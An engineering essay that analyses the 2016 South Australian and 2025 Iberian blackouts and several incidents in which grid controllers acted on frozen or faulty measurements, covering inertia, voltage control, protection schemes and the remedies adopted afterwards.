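With frequency falling at 6 hertz per second, the first customers would have lost power only once it had dropped to between 48.1 and 47.5 hertz. A block set to disconnect at 48 hertz would have disconnected at 47.1 at best. AEMO's simulations showed that load shedding could stop a fall of up to 3 hertz per second with high confidence, but had little chance of stopping one above 4. SCADA recorded that 932 megawatts of load shedding had operated, but its readings were too far apart to show whether the breakers opened before or after the grid collapsed.

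South Australia's grid had separated from Victoria's three times before in similar circumstances, each time after a coal plant lost generation, and most of the state had kept its power. Applying the formula to AEMO's figures for the peak flow on Heywood shows how much inertia mattered.

| Separation | Peak flow on Heywood | Stored energy | RoCoF from the formula | Demand cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
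| December 1999 | 950 MW | 10,693 MWs | 2.2 Hz/s | 1,130 MW |
| March 2004 | 825 MW | 7,617 MWs | 2.7 Hz/s | 650 MW |
| March 2005 | 900 MW | 11,127 MWs | 2.0 Hz/s | 580 MW |
| September 2016 | 890 MW | 3,000 MWs | 7.4 Hz/s | 1,895 MW (all) |

The flows were much the same each time, but in 2016 the system had less than half as much stored energy as in any earlier case. Low inertia was only part of the problem. AEMO calculated that even if load shedding had worked as designed, about 800 megawatts of demand would have remained, possibly too much for the generators still running.

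### The wrong signal, and the short time before separation

Load shedding also started too late because frequency was a poor warning sign. While Heywood was connected, the rest of the Australian grid held frequency above 49 hertz, so the load-shedding relays did not act. The danger was visible in the angle between the two ends of the link, which began to grow rapidly about 0.6 seconds before the separation.

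AEMO simulated a scheme that disconnected 600 megawatts of customers in three steps, 100 milliseconds apart, once this angle passed 60 degrees. In the simulation, Heywood stayed connected and the state kept most of its supply, although the sudden loss of demand raised voltages enough to disconnect several more generators. AEMO also simulated disconnecting 900 megawatts immediately after the separation. This failed because high voltage tripped too many generators, and disconnecting less demand would not have stopped the fall in frequency.

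Recorders across most of the state showed a frequency of 47 to 48 hertz at the instant of separation, then a brief rebound to 49.2. AEMO could not tell whether the frequency had really moved that way or whether a sudden jump in voltage angle had distorted the calculation. A controller using those readings would have had a few tenths of a second to accept or reject them.

A controller would have had more time if it had reacted to the first wind farms, which began to cut output at 16:18:08.8, more than six seconds before the next group. It could have used that time to reduce the flow on Heywood by disconnecting customers, or by discharging batteries if there had been any. But the link was still stable, and AEMO's models gave no reason to expect more losses. To act then, the controller would have needed a rule for responding when equipment behaves differently from its model, even before anyone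 knows why.

### The dispute over blame

The final report found that variation in the wind was not a material factor, and that high winds had shut down only about 35 of the 456 megawatts lost. The state's energy minister had already made the same distinction in parliament. The report still reached the public through headlines such as "AEMO finds wind farms to blame", in SBS's *South Australia blackout*. AGL, which operated some of the wind farms, responded that they had performed in line with their design, the performance standards and their licences.

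The failure came from turbine settings, and different settings worked at similar farms, so it is misleading to say that wind power caused the blackout. Wind power was still relevant, because wind farms had replaced the spinning generators that had slowed the fall in frequency in earlier separations.

AEMO's preparation for the storm also drew criticism. At 08:30 it had assessed the risk using a forecast of gusts up to 120 kilometres per hour, and it did not reassess when the forecast rose to 140 that afternoon. AEMO maintained that reassessing would not have changed its decision. It also simulated having prepared for the loss of six vulnerable lines at once, and the blackout still occurred in the simulation. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER)'s *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had broken five clauses of the market rules, including one that required it to take all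 reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions. It found no breach of AEMO's core duties to run the market and keep the grid secure. According to the AER's *Black system event compliance report Recommendations Outcomes*, the regulator separately examined the events immediately before the blackout, and some related issues went to court.

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules, concentrated on them in its review. *Review of the System Black Event in South Australia* (2019) lists changes the AEMC had made in 2017 and 2018 to the guidelines for generator models, the performance standards for generators and the rules for emergency frequency control. The review's final report, *Mechanisms to enhance resilience in the power system* (2019), treated the blackout as a question of how the whole grid withstands extreme events. AEMO and the AEMC were also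 judging arrangements they had helped to run or write, but AEMO's main technical finding, that the limits caused the loss of output, does not depend on who was at fault. The turbine manufacturers and wind farm operators supplied the settings, and Waterloo is a useful comparison.

### New settings and limits on imports

The quickest fix was to change the settings. After their owners advised that the turbines could tolerate more ride-throughs without damage, the affected wind farms with a limit of two in two minutes raised it to at least six, and those with a limit of five raised it to 20. On 3 March 2017 three severe faults struck the state's grid within two seconds, and the farms whose limit had been two stayed connected. AEMO judged that the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of their turbines.

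Within a week of the blackout, AEMO required at least three large gas or other thermal units to run at all times. The state government also ordered AEMO to keep imports low enough that losing Heywood would not make frequency fall faster than 3 hertz per second. By the formula, with 3,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the flow can be no higher than 360 megawatts, compared with about 510 before the wind farms cut their output. The limit constrained imports about 15% of the time over the following five months.

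That limit covers the loss of Heywood alone. If 456 megawatts of wind power had disappeared first, as in 2016, the flow would have risen from 360 to 816 megawatts and frequency would have fallen at 6.8 hertz per second. AEMO therefore added a stricter limit of 250 megawatts for periods when forecasters expect destructive winds. AEMO (2023) explains that a sudden loss of 500 megawatts would then raise the flow to about 750, which Heywood can carry without tripping. According to the AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023), this arrangement gained formal status as a "protected event" in June 2019. In 2023 the panel proposed ending that status because newer rules allowed AEMO to impose the same limit without it.

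Since late 2021, the state has also drawn inertia from four synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that stay connected to the grid without burning fuel. They allowed AEMO to reduce the minimum to two large synchronous generators or their equivalent. AEMO's *Reduction of Minimum Synchronous Generators in South Australia* (2025) describes studies on whether the state still needs those two.

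### Automatic protection for the interconnectors

South Australia also built the kind of scheme that AEMO had simulated, called the System Integrity Protection Scheme. Bones describes its three stages in *Insights from 2016 South Australian Blackout*. When the scheme detects signs that the state may lose synchronism with Victoria, it first discharges batteries and then disconnects about 200 megawatts of customer load. If both steps fail, it separates the state from Victoria.

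AEMO (2018) recommended an upgrade, which became the Wide Area Protection Scheme. It keeps the same three stages but uses PMUs to detect the approaching loss of synchronism more accurately. ElectraNet, which owns the state's transmission network, planned to develop it further for a second interconnector, to New South Wales. *Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements*, by Norris, Khan and colleagues, describes the resulting scheme, which has two parts. One responds when it detects that an interconnector has opened. The other uses PMU readings to respond to signs of stress, whatever caused them, so it can work even if operators don't know about a setting in a wind turbine.

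The second part uses a version of the RoCoF formula. After a power plant fails, the flow on an interconnector takes about a second to reach its peak, so the flow alone understates the loss. The scheme adds the power that spinning machines are giving up as they slow:

total deficit = power imported + (constant × inertia × rate at which frequency is falling)

This gives an earlier estimate, but it depends on a figure for the state's inertia. If that figure is out of date, the estimated deficit will be wrong even if the PMU readings are accurate.

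### What the scheme does when data fails

The design relies mainly on duplication. Norris and colleagues describe two separate sites that each receive data from 28 PMUs over two connections, and a trip signal from either site is enough to trigger a response. The scheme combines data from several PMUs in each region, which reduces the effect of any one of them. It doesn't request lost data again, because the data would arrive too late to be useful. If a network connection fails, the backup takes over within a few hundred milliseconds, but in 2016 only about 600 milliseconds passed between the first clear sign of trouble and the separation.

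Norris and colleagues do not give a rule for what the scheme should do if too many PMUs stop reporting or their readings freeze. The nearest thing to a published fallback is in an earlier design document for ElectraNet, Dayal's *SA Energy Transformation RIT-T Special Protection Scheme* (2019), which requires that no single failure stop the scheme from acting when needed or make it act when it isn't needed. To prevent false alarms, two independent detectors must agree. The scheme also monitors its own communication links continuously.

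If the scheme is out of service, the operator lowers the limit on the two interconnectors' combined flow. Dayal calculated that with both interconnectors running, the state could import up to 1,300 megawatts, and that below 800 megawatts it could lose either one without needing the scheme. The lower limit therefore lets the grid operate without the controller. This suits a grid with low inertia, because people have time to reduce imports before a fault but no time to do the controller's job during one. However, someone must first know that the scheme has failed. A frozen PMU reading that passed the scheme's checks would leave imports high and the protection unreliable.

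Engineers first test the scheme by playing recorded simulations through it and checking when it triggers. They then connect it to a simulated grid that responds to its actions, so that a badly sized response can show up as a new disturbance. *Closed loop analysis of WAMPAC solutions in South Australian power grid* (2026) reports tests of this second kind, using a model of South Australia's grid. The scheme performed robustly in several kinds of event and disconnected fewer customers than conventional load shedding would have.

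## The 2025 Iberian blackout: unseen solar plants and switching by hand

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people had no electricity, some for up to 16 hours, and a small area of south-west France briefly lost supply. The blackout came 84 seconds after the voltage first began to rise steadily.

The main cause of the blackout was weak voltage control, not a monitoring failure as in 2003. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, could see the voltages on their own network, but they had no live readings from small solar units. Many generators also had relay settings that did not follow the rules, and staff had to switch shunt reactors by hand.

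ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by high voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that engineers had paid far more attention to low voltage. Ride-through rules, for example, mostly concern sudden dips like those in South Australia.

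### A grid with little room for higher voltage

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity at midday, much of it in the south-west, and the country was exporting about 5,000 megawatts. Under Spanish rules these plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. Only conventional plants had to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady.

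Few large conventional plants were running. Red Eléctrica had ten to control voltage, the lowest number of 2025. One of the two it had chosen for the south-west became unavailable the night before. Red Eléctrica scheduled no replacement overnight, and a plant it called on later could not connect in time. Red Eléctrica (2025) points out that more than 40 conventional units with a duty to control voltage were connected, but that figure covers every such unit above 30 megawatts, not just the large ones designated for the day.

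Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most European operators keep theirs below 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some could legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

Two sharp voltage changes gave warning before the blackout. On 22 April, voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts at some substations. On the morning of the blackout, it changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, and some large customers' relays disconnected them. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, reports both events. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa commissioned the review. Both own power plants and have a stake in the dispute over blame, so EPRI's measurements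 deserve more weight than its choice of what to criticise.

### Two oscillations and their remedies

In an oscillation, generators in one region speed up and slow down slightly against those in another, and the power flowing between them swings back and forth. Two oscillations occurred in the half hour before the blackout. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing every 1.6 seconds (0.63 hertz). Investigators traced it to the inverter controls of a plant in southern Spain, which Red Eléctrica (2026) places in Badajoz province. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with a swing every five seconds (0.2 hertz). Iberia's generators swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern operators knew well.

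Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, and both oscillations died away. But most of the remedies raised the voltage:

- They reconnected ten transmission lines. This spread the same power over more lines, and lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb.
- They cut exports to France by reducing output from plants in the south, which lightened the load on lines across Spain.
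- They disconnected some shunt reactors, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations.
- They switched a direct-current link to France from a mode that imitates an ordinary line to one that exports a constant amount of power. This did not directly change the voltage, but the link went on exporting after Spain began to lose generation.

EPRI questions whether the procedure suited the problem. It estimated the damping ratio, a measure of how fast an oscillation fades, at 1% or less during four of that morning's oscillations. Good practice is at least 5%. Each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before at a ratio of 5%, but about 6% smaller at 1%. EPRI suggests that fast-starting hydro plants could have supplied both damping and voltage control, though it does not show that they would have prevented the blackout. It notes that no public report explains why Red Eléctrica did not use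 these plants.

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and voltages were below 420 kilovolts. An operator checking the transmission grid against its limits would have found nothing wrong.

### From 12:32:00 to the blackout

The times and amounts below come from the ENTSO-E panel, with some details from Bialek and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
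| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce output | About 500 MW by 12:32:48 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnect or cut output | 208 MW |
| Same period | Local grids draw more power from the transmission grid | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
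| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 | Voltage rises sharply in southern Spain, then in Portugal | Many more plants trip |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips | |
| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips | Blackout |

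Investigators could not fully explain the first stage. EPRI observes that Spanish wind and solar plants often changed their output quickly when the market price crossed zero, and that Spain had no general limit on how fast they could change it. A sudden reduction in output mainly affects frequency in countries where these plants control voltage, but in Spain it also raised the voltage.

### Why each lost generator raised the voltage

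The first reason was that Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces, so cutting output by 500 megawatts removed up to about 100 megavars of absorption. When a plant disconnected, all of its absorption stopped at once. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) put the loss near Granada at 355 megawatts and 165 megavars. That is more reactive power than a power factor of 0.98 would give, probably in part because the transformers between the plants and the grid also absorb it.

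Transmission lines added to the rise. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current:

net production = (a × voltage²) − (b × current²)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the line. If a plant disconnects and the current on a line halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power. A 5% rise in voltage increases the reactive power the line produces by about 10%. Both changes push the voltage higher, which brings the next plant closer to the limit at which its relay disconnects it.

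Many of the plants that tripped were connected through shared substations, where transformers step the voltage down from 400 to 220 kilovolts. These transformers can adjust the ratio between the two voltages, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment. According to EPRI, voltage on the 400-kilovolt side sometimes rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. Voltage on the 220-kilovolt side could therefore become too high while the 400-kilovolt side was still within its limit. This helps explain why plants disconnected before 12:33:18, when transmission voltages were still below 435 kilovolts.

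As Spain lost generation, the alternating-current lines from France had to make up the deficit, including the power the direct-current link was still exporting. The two grids then lost synchronism, as South Australia and Victoria had in 2016, and relays separated them, which protected the rest of Europe.

### Why load shedding and inertia could not save the grid

Load shedding in Spain and Portugal starts when frequency falls, but frequency did not fall significantly until about 12:33:19. By then voltage had been rising for more than a minute. The load-shedding relays disconnected pumps at hydro plants and then blocks of customers, and the ENTSO-E panel found that they did so as designed.

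Load shedding, which disconnects customers, corrects a shortage of power, but Spain's problem was a surplus of reactive power. Customers' motors and other equipment absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them added to the surplus. It also reduced the current on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Load shedding can remove generation too, because some of the local circuits it disconnects carry solar power. EPRI concludes that load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse. Bialek agrees, but notes the investigation's finding that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

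Red Eléctrica (2025) rejected the many early explanations that blamed a lack of inertia, stating that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends. The panel simulated the event with much more inertia and concluded that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values" (quoted in UK Energy Research Centre, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

Inertia slows changes in frequency but does not absorb reactive power. More large conventional plants could have helped, as people who blamed too few spinning generators argued, but by controlling voltage rather than by adding inertia. Wind and solar plants with different control settings could also have helped, as could machines that supply reactive power without burning fuel.

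### What the control rooms could not see

Local grid companies had no actual production data for solar units below 1 megawatt, most of them on rooftops, according to pv magazine. When these units disconnected, control room operators saw only higher demand. The extra 317 megawatts in the first stage came partly from lost solar power and partly from equipment that uses more power at a higher voltage, but the exact split is unknown. In June 2025 Red Eléctrica was still describing an "anomalous growth in demand", according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

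The best evidence came from two inverter manufacturers, which voluntarily gave the panel combined data from their customers' systems. Many of the inverters had tripped as transmission voltage rose. According to Enlit, the panel also found that the time inverters take to reconnect had an important effect on how much generation was missing. A controller with data only on installed solar capacity could not have determined how much was still waiting to reconnect after the oscillations.

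Many larger plants also had unexpected settings, as in South Australia. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief rise to pass. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections. Its contingency analysis followed the N-1 standard, which does not cover the loss of nine plants in quick succession.

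PMUs were too sparse to locate problems quickly. EPRI understands that Spain had installed them on important transmission lines but not at power plants. To find the source of the oscillations, EPRI analysed data from 74 PMU channels, each with 50 readings a second. The closest match was a PMU at a substation near Mérida, in Badajoz province, but without readings from the plants EPRI could identify only a likely area. The source matters because, if one plant is forcing the oscillation, the best remedy is to correct or disconnect that plant, and reconnecting lines may do little.

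The broad explanation of the blackout is well supported, but the missing data make the sequence in the final seconds less certain. Several plant owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, and the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips at 12:33:17. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that some clocks were not accurate enough to establish the order of events, and that the list of trips may be incomplete.

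### Reactors that staff had to switch by hand

Spain still had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. The ENTSO-E panel found that shunt reactors with about 58% of the fleet's capacity were connected at 12:32, which left about 42% unused. Accounts of an industry study give a figure of 4,900 megavars available out of 13,000, which covers Spain's total capacity to absorb reactive power, not just its reactors.

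Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when voltage was low during the oscillations. To reconnect one, an operator had to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and send the command. Switching reactors by hand had helped steady the voltage until 12:32, but after that the voltage rose too fast for manual switching.

The operators had already been switching equipment all morning. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual actions that affected voltage, mostly on reactors and transmission lines. Staff switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link.

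That made 24 changes in ten minutes. Contingency analysis and similar tools typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes, so a program running every five minutes would have missed about 12 changes between one run and the next. An operator could have been looking at an analysis that was correct when it ran but no longer matched the grid. EPRI does not know which tools Red Eléctrica had or what they showed that day, so this risk is plausible but has not been established as a cause.

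Recordings of telephone calls suggest that operators recognised the wider problem. They told a local grid company that the south had too few generators able to control voltage, and that the market's ranking of plants by price was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators thought they had the authority to override that ranking, and better measurements would not have settled that question for them.

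Other countries switch some of this equipment automatically. France automatically switches about half of its reactors and capacitor banks, using controllers that respond to local voltage. EPRI also describes a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, during which 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the switching helped prevent a collapse.

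### Who was to blame

In its June 2025 report, the Spanish government's committee blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the generators. According to pv magazine, the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that Red Eléctrica had planned too little voltage control and that the generators responsible for it had absorbed less reactive power than expected.

Red Eléctrica holds the generators responsible. It responded to the panel's final report with a statement titled "Red Eléctrica no falló" ("Red Eléctrica did not fail"), in which it pointed out that the panel did not list the company's scheduling of power plants among the causes. It added that panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the grid survived if conventional generators absorbed more reactive power.

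The power companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Strategic Energy, a study their association, aelēc, commissioned from Compass Lexecon and INESC TEC found too little capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management of the grid. EPRI also questions whether the panel's targets for conventional generators accounted for the limits of individual plants, especially nuclear ones, where staff make adjustments by hand to reach the grid-side voltage target.

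The panel describes a combination of causes and explicitly does not assign liability. Its findings support part of each side's case. Several conventional generators did fall short of their targets, but the panel also lists as a cause the manual operation of reactors, which are part of Red Eléctrica's grid. Red Eléctrica leaves this out of its summary of the main causes. The claim that Red Eléctrica "did not fail" therefore goes further than the panel's report.

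The rules themselves were weak. A conventional generator complied if it met its reactive power target in 75% of the readings taken every five minutes over an hour, so it could miss the target for a quarter of an hour without penalty. The entire 84-second collapse could fall between two readings. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows a similar gap in the European scale for grid incidents. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, and Spain's lasted 16.

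In April 2026 the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" breaches of electricity law, and against the large generating companies for alleged "serious" ones. Bialek reported in August that the proceedings had not yet produced results.

### The case for automatic voltage control

The blackout is a good argument for automation, particularly for simple controllers that use local readings. A reactor's controller can measure the voltage at its own substation and connect the reactor when that voltage is too high. It doesn't need a state estimator, a map of the grid or data on rooftop solar. The panel's simulations suggest that absorbing more reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and about 42% of the reactor capacity was available to help do this.

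Some further support comes from Portugal, which required wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt to help control voltage. No generators tripped there until the cascade had spread from Spain. Portugal's grid also differed in other ways, including a lower voltage limit, so this does not prove that the same rule would have prevented the blackout in Spain.

The reactors' settings would have mattered a great deal. If voltage climbed from 420 to 435 kilovolts in 30 seconds, a reactor set to connect after ten seconds above 420 could have acted in time, but one set to wait for 435 would have been too late, because plants were already disconnecting below that level. After 12:33:16, when 1,655 megawatts tripped in about two seconds, almost any delay would have been too long.

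But a controller that acts too quickly can make an oscillation worse. During the second oscillation, voltage rose and fell every five seconds, so a controller that reacted within a second could have connected a reactor on one half of the swing and disconnected it on the other. Designers can avoid this by averaging the voltage over several swings, although that takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save. Red Eléctrica correctly argues that reactors, which change the voltage in steps, cannot replace generators that adjust it continuously, but slower equipment could still have reduced the voltage rise before the final seconds.

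A central controller could coordinate reactors, power plants and exports, which local controllers cannot do, but it would need an accurate model of the whole grid. If it had relied on an analysis several minutes old, it could have disconnected a reactor to correct a low voltage that no longer existed. If its model had treated rooftop solar as lower demand, it would not have predicted that these units would trip. A controller designed or trained only to stop oscillations could well have repeated the operators' trade-off by reconnecting lines and cutting exports.

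It is probably safest to let local controllers handle fast voltage changes and have a central controller keep enough reactive power in reserve beforehand. The local controllers would keep working if telemetry failed, but they would still need protection against a bad sensor, since a voltage reading frozen at 12:31 would have kept a reactor disconnected throughout the collapse. The central controller would need to check how old its model was before each action, and stop making rapid changes when it could no longer keep the model up to date.

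### What Spain has changed

The largest change lets wind and solar plants control voltage. Spain updated its operating procedure to allow this on 12 June 2025, according to Strategic Energy. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the need before the blackout and was waiting for regulatory approval. Red Eléctrica began authorising plants to provide this service in October 2025, and Spain had adopted further voltage rules by 2026.

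A royal decree of November 2025 required Red Eléctrica to review how plants damp oscillations and respond to fast voltage changes, and what monitoring is needed to investigate incidents. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) set out a wider plan in March, covering voltage limits, load shedding, shared substations and data exchange between transmission and local grids. The plan is advisory, so its measures take effect only as the responsible bodies adopt them.

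The 22 recommendations the ENTSO-E panel made that month are also voluntary. The panel asked grid operators to automate shunt reactors, keep enough reactive power in reserve and display that reserve in real time. It said Spain should return to the normal European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. It also called for more PMUs, checks on relay settings after every unexpected trip, and small solar units that can ride through high voltage. Under its recommendations, load shedding should take account of local solar power, and defence plans should respond to fast voltage changes as well as falling frequency.

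Red Eléctrica said in March 2026 that Spain had implemented many of these measures or was doing so, and that it would study whether the others were practical. It did not say how many of its reactors now switch automatically. Allowing wind and solar plants to control voltage addresses one of the main causes, but operators will still have to switch any reactors without automatic controls by hand.

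## Incidents in which automatic controllers acted on wrong measurements

In the three blackouts, most automatic equipment measured the grid correctly. The harm came mainly from settings, missing information, or people who did not know that a tool had failed. Smaller incidents in Germany, Florida, California and Texas are more directly relevant to what a controller should do with bad data. In each, a conventional controller worked as designed but disturbed the grid because it acted on a wrong reading.

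### Germany: 44 hours of frozen readings

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunications link between substations at St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany failed. The link carried readings from four cross-border power lines to the transmission operator TenneT Germany. TenneT's load-frequency controller kept using the last values it had received, which added up to an export of 723 megawatts. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, the system transmitted a new value only when the reading changed, so a failed link looked the same as a steady flow.

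German wind farms were producing 34,000 megawatts when the readings froze. Their output later fell to as little as 4,000 megawatts, and at times the four lines carried up to 330 megawatts into Germany. The controller still used the frozen reading of 723 megawatts flowing out, so its error reached about 1,000 megawatts.

Load-frequency control works from a figure called the area control error:

control error = (measured export − scheduled export) + K × (frequency − 50)

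K is the number of megawatts by which the area should respond to a one-hertz change in frequency. A positive result means that the area appears to have a surplus, so the controller lowers the output of its power plants. In the following example, an area should export 2,000 megawatts throughout, and the reading for some of its lines freezes at 700 megawatts. For simplicity, the example leaves out the frequency term and assumes that every cut in generation lowers the flow on the other lines by the same amount. A negative flow is an import.

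| Step | Frozen lines, reading | Frozen lines, true flow | Other lines | Export the controller calculates | True export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings freeze | 700 | 700 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Power shifts to the other lines | 700 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Controller cuts 500 MW | 700 | 200 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Power shifts again | 700 | −300 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Controller cuts another 500 MW | 700 | −300 | 1,300 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

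Whenever the true flow on the lines with frozen measurements falls, the controller calculates a surplus that doesn't exist and cuts generation to remove it. By the end, the area is 1,000 megawatts short, but the controller calculates that it is balanced.

No other controller in Europe made up the shortage. When frequency falls, generators everywhere automatically supply a little more, which raises their areas' exports. The K term cancels that increase so that each area corrects only its own imbalance. Frequency therefore stayed about 30 millihertz low on average. ENTSO-E puts the whole grid's response at about 27,000 megawatts per hertz, so an error of 1,000 megawatts lowers frequency by about 37 millihertz. The deviation peaked at 60 millihertz, so other imbalances probably added to it.

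### Three checks that found nothing

Amprion, the German operator that monitors frequency for the northern part of the continental grid, noticed the deviation at about 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after it began. The existing procedure had no trigger for deviations below 50 millihertz.

Amprion and its Swiss counterpart, Swissgrid, then added up the control errors of all the areas. One area's export is another's import, so the export terms cancel and the total should equal the grid's overall K multiplied by the frequency deviation. With the frequency 30 millihertz low, the total should have been about −810 megawatts. It was positive, which showed that at least one operator was using wrong data, but the two companies could not tell from the total which operator it was.

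TenneT checked its controller's inputs at 17:00 and found that the main and backup values for each line agreed, but equipment at the control centre had copied both from a single incoming value. At 23:00 TenneT telephoned its neighbours to compare flows. These also matched, because the staff were comparing correct figures measured at other substations rather than the frozen values inside the controller.

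TenneT's SCADA system and state estimator had the correct flows throughout. Staff found the fault the next morning when they compared those flows with the controller's inputs, and they corrected it at 09:37.

By then the error had contributed to a much larger disturbance. European power plants change their output abruptly at the turn of the hour to follow the market's hourly schedules, while demand changes gradually, so frequency often dips for some minutes. On the evening of 10 January, one of these dips added to the existing deviation, and at 21:02 frequency fell to 49.808 hertz. An automatic scheme in France disconnected about 1,700 megawatts of industrial customers whose contracts allowed it. Almost all of the continent's fast reserves were in use, and another large failure could have forced operators to cut off more customers.

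Operators in Serbia had noticed the low frequency and kept a 300-megawatt pumped-storage unit running past its planned shutdown. They could do this without knowing the cause because their frequency reading was correct.

### The dispute over the cause, and the remedies of 2021

Three of the five recommendations in ENTSO-E's report concerned the hourly dips. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the frozen measurements had caused the incident and the dips had only made it worse. It worried that market participants would bear the burden of a wrong remedy.

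The figures support part of each position. Frequency was already about 60 millihertz low before the schedule change lowered it by about 130 more, roughly twice the earlier deviation. But dips of this kind happened every day, whereas frequency had not been so far from 50 hertz since 2006. Without the frozen readings, it would probably have fallen only to about 49.87 hertz. Both organisations also had an interest in the answer, since ENTSO-E represents the grid operators and Eurelectric's members would have to follow any new scheduling rules.

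Eurelectric also asked how operators planned to deal with frozen measurements. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes the practices they developed, some of which would have worked better than others in 2019:

- The main and backup values must come from different sources over different communication paths. This removes the weakness that misled TenneT's staff at 17:00.
- An alarm sounds if a cross-border reading does not change by a set amount within, for instance, one minute. This would probably have exposed the fault almost at once.
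- Software compares each reading with the state estimator's value and can exclude a suspect one from the controller. This would also have worked, because TenneT's estimator was correct.
- Software checks that the flows into and out of a substation add up to zero. This catches a single bad sensor, but it can miss a dead communications link. If all the readings from a substation freeze at the same moment, they go on adding up to zero.

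The last safeguard is an alarm based on clocks that count the cycles of grid power. These clocks run slow when frequency is low, and between 9 and 11 January their lag grew from 14 seconds to 84. Amprion and Swissgrid now receive an alarm if the lag changes by more than six seconds in four hours, which corresponds to an average frequency deviation of about 21 millihertz. At 30 millihertz, the alarm would take about two hours and 47 minutes to sound. It also doesn't identify the operator at fault, but it depends only on frequency and an accurate clock, so a frozen flow reading cannot disable it.

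### Florida: one loose connection

TenneT corrected its readings at 09:37 Central European Time on 11 January. Seven minutes later, a power plant in Florida began to disturb the entire Eastern Interconnection, a grid that covers most of eastern North America and has no connection to Europe's. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces the disturbance to a bad connection in the cabinet of a voltage sensor.

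The controller of a steam turbine used this sensor to calculate the generator's electrical output. When the connection failed, the calculated output fell far below the real output. The controller compared the calculated output with the flow of steam. A gap of more than 20% normally means that the generator has lost its load and the steam could spin the turbine dangerously fast, so the controller closed the valves that admit steam to part of the turbine.

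Steam flow and electrical output then both fell towards zero, and the gap disappeared. A timer reopened the valves, output rose, the gap came back and the controller closed them again. The cycle repeated about every four seconds for 18 minutes, roughly 270 times, and the plant's output swung by about 200 megawatts. Four seconds is close to the natural period at which generators across the region swing against one another, and power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 megawatts.

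For redundancy, three devices each calculated the plant's power output, and the controller required two of them to agree. All three took their voltage readings from the same failed sensor, so they calculated the same wrong value. The plant's protection relays used other voltage sensors and detected nothing unusual, but the controller was not designed to compare its readings with theirs.

Operators at the plant received an alarm about the lost voltage signal and saw the valves opening and closing, but they could not see the alarm that would have shown why. After trying to find the cause and regain control, the superintendent shut the turbine down, which ended the oscillation.

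People elsewhere on the grid knew less. The regional coordinators' shared hotline was out of order, so they telephoned one another individually and passed on some inaccurate information. One organisation took generating units off load-frequency control, which did nothing to stop the oscillation. Others were considering taking larger units offline for safety. They did not confirm the source of the oscillation until several hours later.

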